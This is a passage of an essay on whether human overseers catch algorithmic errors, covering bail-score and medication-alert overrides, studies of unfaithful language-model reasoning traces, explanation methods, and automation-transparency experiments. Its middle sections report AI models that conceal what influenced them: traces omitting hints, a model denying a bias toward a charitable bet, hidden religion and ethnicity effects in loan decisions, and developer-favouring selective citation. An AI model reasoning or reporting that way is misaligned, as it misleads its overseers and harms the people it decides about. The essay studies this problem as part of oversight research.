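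On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These judges saw far more than a score. The report they had on each defendant listed every risk factor that the algorithm used, and their training covered the points system, so they could have recalculated the score by hand. The report also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges, the defendant's address, and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

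Skilled and unskilled judges used the algorithm's own risk factors in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events, becoming less likely to release other defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the drop reached about 12 percentage points. Private information made some judges better than the algorithm and most worse, which supports Dawes and colleagues' warning that experts find too many exceptions.

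A recommendation can also influence judges without giving them new information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that the underlying predictions had not changed. Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. If that is right, a bare recommendation influences judges partly by protecting them from blame, and an explanation would not necessarily weaken that influence.

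Some overrides reflect a disagreement about goals. In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk assessment intended to keep the lowest-risk quarter of people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative punishment received one. The recommendation was a ticked box on the cover sheet, and the judge could find the exact score, the details of the offense, and the person's record in the worksheets. A judge who ignored the recommendation did not have to justify the decision, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the guidelines.

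The box did have some effect. People who scored just low enough to get it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who narrowly missed it. But judges were consistently lenient toward young defendants, whose age gave them high scores. If judges had fully complied, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. Virginia's courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. Telling a judge that the defendant is 19 would not settle whether youth should count for or against the defendant.

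In the 2024 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, the risk assessment did not reduce incarceration or detectably improve public safety. Their simulations suggest that following the assessment strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

### Medication alerts

Hospital doctors override automated advice more than any other group discussed here. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or an interaction with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The alerts usually name the type of problem, so they are not quite bare verdicts. But Poly and colleagues note that many do not make clear why they appeared, and link this to excessive overriding.

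Clinicians override alerts partly because there are so many. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians there overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, and for more than a third of the alerts they gave no reason. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit and cause clinicians to miss the alerts that matter.

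Clinicians also know things about the patient that the alert doesn't take into account. In Poly and colleagues' review, two of the most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had already taken such a painkiller but, by the study's counts, only 37 of the other 949 (4%). The override rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, where doctors may see more long-term users of these drugs.

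Clinicians sometimes override an alert without disagreeing with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again. Conversely, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who appeared to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again, so the researchers counted identical orders within 48 hours as overrides.

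Reviewers have also checked patients' records to see whether overrides were justified. Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, they approved between 29.4% and 100% of overrides. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%, probably because the reviewers' criteria varied as well as the doctors' judgment. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at 496 overrides of interaction alerts by the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often. Reviewers considered 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. Some of the remaining overrides exposed patients to serious risks, including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

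### How often and how well

A doctor can achieve a high share of appropriate overrides without reading any alerts, so a high share does not by itself show good judgment. Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 alerts, 850 unnecessary and 150 warranted. The table compares three doctors who each receive all of them.

| What the doctor does | Alerts overridden | Share of overrides that are appropriate | Correct rejection rate | Warranted alerts heeded |
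|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every alert | 1,000 | 85% | 100% | 0 of 150 |
| Dismisses 90% at random | 900 | 85% | 90% | 15 of 150 |
| Reads each alert, then decides | 900 | 90% | 95% | 60 of 150 |

The doctor who reads the alerts overrides exactly as many as the one who dismisses 90% at random, but heeds four times as many of the warranted ones. Yet the share of overrides that are appropriate is nearly the same for both, and the correct rejection rate is highest for the doctor who ignores every alert. To distinguish the three doctors, we need to know how often each overrides warranted alerts and how often each overrides unnecessary ones. One hospital study in Poly and colleagues' review reported that clinicians overrode 96.2% of alerts and that 84.5% of the overrides were appropriate. Those figures are close to what we would see if the clinicians had dismissed every alert.

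The skilled and unskilled bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. Override rates can also change without decisions improving. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

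### What an explanation would have to add

People often overrule a bare score, and the hotline screeners did so with some skill. It is more plausible that people cannot overrule a score when they have little else to go on, or when they have other information but no time or reason to look at it. The bank employees in the SCHUFA case were close to this situation. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant and can open the file is in a better position, similar to the screeners'.

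The argument for explanations therefore has to be that they lead to better overrides. The bail study gives some reason to doubt this, because most judges overrode badly even though they could see every factor behind the score. But none of these field studies compared the same score with and without an explanation, so they cannot show what difference an explanation would have made.

De-Arteaga and colleagues considered what might have happened if Allegheny County's tool had displayed the facts behind each score. Screeners might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault. Or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, which had protected them from the error.

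## Does a reasoning trace show how the decision was reached?

If Allegheny County's tool had displayed the facts behind each score, screeners could have spotted the false zeros only if the display showed the values the tool had actually used. A display that took the correct values from the county's records would have hidden the fault. Likewise, a reasoning trace shows an operator what a model relied on only if the trace is faithful. The first premise of the argument for showing reasons is that it is faithful.

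### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from all the text so far. A reasoning model writes its trace this way, then its answer. Developers often train such models by rewarding correct final answers. This favors traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not they mention everything that influenced the result.

When the model writes "Refuse", it can still draw on the loan application as well as the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes two routes by which information in the prompt can reach the answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. An applicant's surname could affect the recommendation directly, without appearing in the trace. It could also affect the wording of the trace, so that the same debts are described as "manageable" for one applicant and "a serious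 concern" for another. The trace then helps determine the answer, but a reader cannot see what shaped the trace.

### Editing the trace

One test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer stayed the same, the missing sentences had made no difference. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

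The researchers also inserted mistakes into the trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6% and picked a wrong answer from the list.

The model relied most on its trace in the tasks where writing one helped most. Writing a trace raised its accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, but it scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without one. If a model can sort loan applications equally well without a trace, its traces may also have little effect on its decisions. Larger models produced less faithful traces on most of the tasks.

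*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a newer version of the test, which corrupts a step and deletes everything after it. Ye and colleagues (2026), as summarized in Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of a trace had less and less influence on the answer.

A lender could run this kind of test by changing "debts take up 45% of income" to "15%" in a trace. If the model still recommended refusal, either the debts did not matter or the other reasons were enough without them. But editing a trace cannot reveal a reason that the model left out of it.

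### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace leaves out reasons, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace cites the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose traces cite the hint.

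Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that suggested answers and patterns in the position of correct answers influenced models whose traces never mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) then tested reasoning models with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a more detailed trace is not necessarily more complete.

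Young repeated the test on 12 models released for anyone to run. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5% for all models combined, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The exact figures depend on the classification method, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Even for the model with the highest rate, the traces for about one in ten influenced answers did not acknowledge the hint.

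These tests are less useful for the newest models, which often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for influences from a model's own preferences. In one test, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so an unaffected model's estimates would fall on each side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the charitable side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

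Traces from Gemini and Qwen models often included a statement that the model was aiming for the donation, while those from Claude models often included a denial. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated claims in the trace that the figure was honest. An attentive reader could have become suspicious, but only by disregarding those claims. The bet is an artificial case, and Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

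Whether a trace discloses an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's political or ethical leanings. Among answers that matched those leanings, they counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model disclosed this less often when the information was in a retrieved document than when the same words were in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw material such as emails. Some answers may have matched by coincidence, but that would not easily explain the gap between identical texts in different places. A lending system that retrieves bank statements and correspondence would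 resemble the retrieved-document condition, in which models disclosed less.

### From the raw trace to the screen

The loan officer may never see the raw trace. *ReTrace* cites an average trace length of more than 15,000 tokens for one small model working on mathematical questions, so developers have good reason to shorten traces for display. But summarizing a trace disconnects a conclusion from the particular steps behind it, and can leave out an influence that appears in the raw trace.

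Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the trace and the visible answer for related keywords.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of cases, the answer did not mention the hint. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention it in any of 819 answers, although keywords such as "source" appeared in 93% of its traces. A keyword shows only that the subject may have come up, not that the hint's influence was acknowledged, so the true rate of disclosure in the traces was probably lower.

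A summary can also make a trace look more faithful than it is. Betley and colleagues compared raw and summarized traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the raw traces almost never mentioned the donation's influence. The summaries sometimes left out assurances of honesty, and sometimes added a statement that the threshold had affected the estimate. When an officer reads a summary, therefore, either the summary or the trace behind it may be unfaithful.

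### Loan decisions that depend on an unstated ground

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for hidden influences on their loan decisions. The models received up to 2,500 synthetic applications in pairs that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. An influence counted as unstated if the models cited it in at most 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

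Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one such pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one trace and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. The model also favored minority ethnic applicants by 6 points in one version of the test. Five of the seven models favored women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and three favored applicants who seemed proficient in English.

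The size of these effects is uncertain. A language model wrote the variations and may have changed more than the researchers intended, and about a third of the biases detected across the study's three tasks had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The models tested are also no longer the most advanced. But *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) also found differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender when it added realistic details to hiring tasks, and the models' traces gave no sign of them.

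In a batch of 200 loan applications, an effect of 3.7 percentage points would amount to about seven decisions. An officer who read all 200 traces could not tell which decisions those were.

### Explanations computed afterwards

Feature attributions don't rely on the explanation a model generates, but they can be unfaithful for a different reason. Two of the most common methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP, approximate the model from its inputs and outputs. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. SHAP measures how the output changes as facts are added in different combinations, with other applicants' values in place of the missing facts.

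The two can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose a reference applicant has a 0.75 chance of repaying. Our applicant's low income lowers this by 0.15. High debt and a short time in the job have no effect separately, but together they lower it by another 0.20, to 0.40.

| Fact | SHAP | LIME, using only very similar copies |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| High debt | −0.10 | −0.20 |
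| Short time in job | −0.10 | −0.20 |

SHAP divides the 0.20 equally between debt and job tenure, because the reduction requires both. If LIME gives weight only to copies that differ in a single fact, it assigns the full 0.20 to each, because changing either one would remove the reduction. SHAP therefore ranks low income as the main reason for refusal, while LIME ranks it as the least important of the three.

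Such disagreements are common in practice. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 had encountered them. One described a loan refusal for which one explanation counted bankruptcy against the applicant and another counted it in the applicant's favor. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either chose between conflicting explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favorite method, or did not know how to choose. In a credit model examined in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME ranked owning a home outright as the top factor, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

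Using only one method hides the disagreement without resolving it. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest factors fairly consistently across different models of credit card default, but that the rankings of other factors varied considerably. It warned lenders against treating an unstable factor as a consistent reason for refusal.

LIME and SHAP also test the model on applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this makes deception possible. A lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against artificial ones, and the explanations would then make the model look fair.

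### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no improvement in these methods can fully solve the problem. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, the reader cannot tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

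An explanation can match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores and concluded that they depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can reproduce scores from a model that does not. An unfaithful explanation can therefore include a factor the model does not use, as well as omit one it does.

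Rudin would replace such tools with models that people can read directly. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. One rule predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, another for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and the last for anyone with more than three. Because these rules are the whole model, a judge can see that it leaves out how serious the current offense is, and a defendant can object that one of the rules depends on sex.

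Rudin suggested banning opaque models from some high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The case is strong for lending models that use a few dozen recorded facts, because simple and complex models often perform similarly on such data. It is weaker for a language model that reads letters and bank statements, because nobody has an equally capable set of rules to replace it. Readability also does not guarantee good overrides. The bail judges could recalculate their algorithm's score by hand, and most still did worse than the algorithm.

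### Removing a source and running the system again

In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the influence of each source on a language model's answer separately instead of asking the model. Their interface lists the documents and data that an AI agent retrieved, ranked by a score. Forty percent of the score depends on how closely a source's text resembles the final answer, and most of the rest on how closely it resembles the intermediate steps. The researchers acknowledge that this measures similarity, not cause, so a payslip could score highly because it resembles the wording of a refusal, even if it didn't influence the refusal.

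The more informative feature is a button that removes a source and runs the system again. In one demonstration, an agent gave career advice to a fictional mathematics student whose social media showed an interest in politics. The social media profile ranked first, and when the researchers excluded it, the recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist.

They also compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked source in three invented scenarios. Without the top source, the new answer's similarity to the original was 0.72 to 0.78, where 1 would mean no measurable difference. Without the bottom source, it was 0.89 to 0.93. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the researchers used one older model and did not report rerunning the system with nothing removed, which would have shown how much its answers vary by chance. In the investment scenario, the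 four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70, so their order may mean very little.

A loan officer could use the same method to test whether a refusal depended on a particular bank statement. If removing the statement repeatedly changed the recommendation, the refusal probably did depend on it. If nothing changed, the statement could still have mattered, because a payslip might contain the same information. Removing documents is also a poor way to test whether ethnicity affected the decision, because a model might infer ethnicity from a name that appears on every page. That test requires changing the name and keeping the rest of the application the same, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

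### Checking the claims against the file

Drawing on Fok and Weld, defenders of traces can reply that a trace's faithfulness matters little as long as the officer can check each stated fact against the file.

This reply works for factual errors. If the trace gives the applicant's salary as 28,000 and the payslip shows 38,000, the officer has found a mistake, whether or not the trace is faithful. Language models do make such mistakes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies summaries that depart from their source documents, and its categories include cases where the reasoning favors reporting the document faithfully but the summary departs from it. Checking the summary against the document can catch the error even when the reasoning contains no sign of it.

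However, finding the mistake does not show that it caused the refusal. The officer still has to correct the salary and run the model again, or reconsider the application without the model. If the trace omits the new job, the officer also cannot infer that the job had no effect on the model's output.

Checking the facts in a trace is far less useful when the decision rests on a hidden ground such as ethnicity or religion, because every stated fact may be true. In the pair of applications that differed only in religion, the debt-to-income ratio was the same in both traces. An officer who checked it would have found it correct in both and seen nothing wrong with either decision.

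True statements can also mislead when they are presented selectively. In another test by Betley and colleagues, users who were considering a better-paid but less interesting job asked for relevant research. A paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful was cited in 50% of Claude Fable 5's responses when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, and a user who looked it up would not have discovered this difference.

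A trace that mentions improper grounds still provides some evidence about them. Young summarizes an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can be informative for monitoring even if they are not fully faithful. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely ethnicity, although in loan cases it described such details as irrelevant. Such a comment gives a lender reason to investigate, but neither its presence nor its absence establishes whether ethnicity affected the decision. An officer cannot determine this by reading one file and its trace. The lender or an auditor would have to run many applications through the model, changing only the applicant's apparent ethnicity.

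## Do operators of automated equipment catch more errors when they see its reasoning?

If a loan officer reads a trace and still signs a mistaken refusal, the trace may have hidden the mistake or the officer may have missed it. Experiments with simulated equipment can distinguish between these possibilities because researchers control when the equipment gives wrong advice and what its display shows. In the experiments below, the researchers wrote both the advice and the reasons so that the displays would be faithful. The results therefore show how people use reasons they can trust.

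This research belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in the field use the term *automation transparency* for how much a display shows of a system's goals, reasoning and expected results.

### Goals, reasoning and projected results

Many of the experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive their surroundings, understand what they mean, and anticipate what will happen next (Wright, Chen and colleagues, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, 2017). Chen's model lists what a machine's display can contribute at each stage. The loan examples in the table are illustrative.

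| Level | Question it answers | What a loan officer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | What is the system trying to do? | It recommends refusal, to limit losses from defaults. |
| 2. Reasoning | Why does it recommend this? | Debts take up much of the income, and the job began eight months ago. |
| 3. Projected results | What should happen, and how sure is the system? | If approved, the applicant has a 0.40 chance of repaying. The estimate is uncertain because few past applicants had a similar history. |

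The levels are kinds of information, and a display can include the third (projected results) without the second (reasoning). An opaque score of 0.40, for example, is a projected result with no reasoning. But experiments usually add the levels cumulatively, so when operators do better with all three levels than with only the first, we can't tell whether the reasoning or the projection helped.

According to the model, operators who know a system's aims, reasoning and likely results can adjust their trust to fit each case. They should therefore accept more of its correct advice and reject more of its wrong advice.

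### Two ways to improve

To test this, researchers score operators separately on right and wrong recommendations. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. The *false acceptance rate*, F, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. A low H indicates disuse, and a high F indicates overreliance.

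Signal detection theory combines H and F into two further measures. It assumes that each recommendation makes a stronger or weaker impression on the operator, who accepts it if the impression exceeds some cut-off. Right recommendations make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary from case to case along a bell curve, so the operator makes mistakes in both directions. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make. *Bias*, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages:

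d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the operator leans toward accepting.

Suppose an aid makes 200 recommendations, of which 150 (75%) are right and 50 are wrong. The table shows one operator's results with a basic display and two ways a fuller display might improve them.

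| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 120 of 150 (H = 0.80) | 30 of 50 (F = 0.40) | 75% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Fuller, with more right advice accepted | 135 of 150 (H = 0.90) | 30 of 50 (F = 0.40) | 82.5% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fuller, with more wrong advice rejected | 120 of 150 (H = 0.80) | 38 of 50 (F = 0.24) | 79% | 1.5 | −0.1 |

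Both improvements raise sensitivity by about the same amount, but in the second row the operator makes 15 more correct decisions without catching any more errors. We therefore can't tell whether transparency reduced overreliance just from a finding that it raised accuracy or sensitivity. An applicant facing a mistaken refusal would benefit only if the officer caught more errors.

### Two hundred missions

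In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found almost exactly the pattern in the second row. They asked 131 students to complete 200 short missions. In each mission, the student chose between two uncrewed vehicles, such as a drone and a boat, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The screen showed how much each factor counted in that mission. It also showed hazards such as rain, which changed a vehicle's figures if they lay on its path.

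An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, then learned whether they and the Recommender were right. They could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

For half of the missions, the display showed only how the Recommender had ranked the importance of time, fuel and detection. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender had rated better on each, which hazards it had included, and how much it had added or subtracted for them. When the advice was wrong, the Recommender had left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. Operators could see the error on the fuller display because the hazard's symbol was missing from a graph or the number beside it differed from the number on the map.

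Conditions were therefore unusually favorable to the argument for showing reasons. The reasons were faithful, the errors showed up in them, and students were free to act on what they found. These are the averages for the 64 students who did not also see confidence labels:

| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
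| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Over 100 missions, the fuller display led students to accept four or five more correct recommendations, but the number of wrong ones they caught hardly changed. They also found the work less demanding with the fuller display and trusted the Recommender more.

The students did override more selectively with the fuller display. These rates imply that about 73% of their overrides were justified, compared with about 62% with the basic display. Some of the unjustified overrides may have been timeouts, which counted as wrong answers. If loan officers behaved the same way, showing them the model's reasons would stop them from approving some applicants it had correctly rejected, but wouldn't help those it had wrongly rejected.

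Whether the students' stronger lean toward agreeing is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If three in four recommendations are right, and accepting wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice, an operator makes the most correct decisions with a bias of ln(0.25/0.75) ÷ d′. That is about −0.6 at the students' sensitivity with the basic display and −0.5 with the fuller one. By this standard, students agreed with the recommendations too rarely on both displays, and the fuller one brought them closer to the best bias. But if accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best bias is zero, and the fuller display moved students further from it.

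These students could probably have caught more errors than they did. On 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they chose the better vehicle 84% of the time, but when the Recommender later gave wrong advice, they did so only 72% or 73% of the time. The comparison is rough because the missions on which it erred may have been harder than the practice ones. But it suggests that students sometimes relied on the Recommender's answer instead of doing work they were capable of doing themselves.

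### Why people missed visible mistakes

One likely reason is that the fuller display showed the Recommender's conclusions as well as its calculations. A green border marked the vehicle with the better score on each measure, and a table labeled the two vehicles "better" and "poorer". When the Recommender miscalculated, these marks could be wrong too. A student who read only the marks would then have seen several apparent reasons to choose the wrong vehicle, all from the same mistake. The student had to compare the graph with the map, one hazard at a time, to find it.

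A discrepancy didn't necessarily mean the recommendation was wrong. In 10% of the missions where the Recommender was right, its calculation contained a mistake too small to change the answer. The researchers included these mistakes so that students could not just choose Plan B whenever they noticed one. Similarly, a loan officer who finds an out-of-date salary still has to work out whether correcting it would change the decision.

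*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people understood the advice they were accepting. In its version of the task, 193 people chose a plan and said whether the Recommender's information was accurate. They scored a hit only if both answers were right. One display showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and the other also showed how it had calculated them.

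Showing the calculation raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, but had no overall effect on correct rejections. People also became better at judging the information behind advice they accepted, so a habit of clicking Plan A can't explain their higher hit rate.

The benefit depended on how reliable the Recommender was. Some participants used a version that was reliable 65% of the time, and others used one that was reliable 90% of the time. When the display showed only final scores, people with the less reliable version had a lower hit rate. Showing the calculation eliminated this difference, so it seems to have kept people from rejecting good advice just because the system had often been wrong before.

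Displaying the calculation didn't make people more alert to the rare errors of the 90%-reliable version. With the calculation displayed, participants rejected 76% of the less reliable version's wrong recommendations but only 65% of the more reliable version's. This difference is uncertain, because each participant saw at most 12 wrong recommendations from the more reliable version, and the overall test for an interaction between display and reliability was not significant. But it fits theories of monitoring in which people check less when they rarely find errors. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether participants had ignored the calculation or had looked at it without understanding it.

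### How far the pattern holds

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of their group's experiments with the vehicle task. On average, fuller displays increased hits, sensitivity, speed and trust, and made the work feel easier. They also made operators more likely to agree with the automation, and did not significantly change correct rejections.

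Two of the six experiments were new, and neither found a significant overall gain in sensitivity. In the first, 73 students studied each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and the basic and fuller displays alternated at random. The researchers suspected that the early look at the mission had made the fuller display less useful, or that the switching had prevented students from learning how to use it. They removed both features for the second experiment, with 88 students. Sensitivity was then higher with the fuller display among students who used it in the last of three blocks of missions, but not among those who used it in the first. People may need practice before a detailed display helps them. They may also not want one, since students who could choose took the fuller display on only 41% of missions.

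The six experiments used nearly the same game, so they are better evidence about that game than about automation in general. A different experiment with several uncrewed vehicles, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), had a worse result. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that greater transparency in that experiment led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and left them less able to tell good advice from bad.

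### Confidence labels

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw a confidence label with every recommendation. They had learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the Recommender was right that often. Operators can learn from such a label when to be suspicious, but not what to look for.

Students who were given labels did no better overall than students who weren't. They did notice the labels, as the following table shows. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and the number of right and wrong recommendations under each label.

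| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if students had always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 88% | 90% |

The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) was nearly the same under both. When the label was "highly confident", students did slightly worse than if they had accepted all the advice, although accepting it all would have meant catching no errors. When the label was "somewhat confident", they did about 22 percentage points better than if they had accepted it all.

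The benefit of the fuller display was no greater on low-confidence missions than on high-confidence ones. The researchers had expected it to be especially useful when confidence was low, and it would seem sensible for a low-confidence label to prompt the operator to study the reasons.

Labels have worked better in some other settings. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) of pilots who received automated advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the system's current confidence were less prone to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always doing the opposite of it. Some pilots reported disagreeing with it as a rule, so they also rejected it when it was right. The students could not use this shortcut,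 because the Recommender's low-confidence advice was still right more often than wrong.

Studies of alarms have also found benefits from graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" instead of a plain alarm. Participants in those studies had a second task, so such labels may be more useful to people who don't have time to check every case, such as a loan officer with 200 files. But Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019) asked people to judge whether there were more orange or blue dots, and found no benefit from an aid that reported its certainty as a rating, a ratio or a percentage.

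### A convoy and its route planner

The best evidence that reasons can help people catch errors comes from the first of two experiments by Wright and colleagues for the US Army. Sixty people, mostly young adults, each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city. A map showed possible hazards along the route, such as roadside bombs. When the convoy approached one, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour. A commander also sent messages reporting whether the hazard was real or had cleared, so participants had all the information they needed to judge the suggestion.

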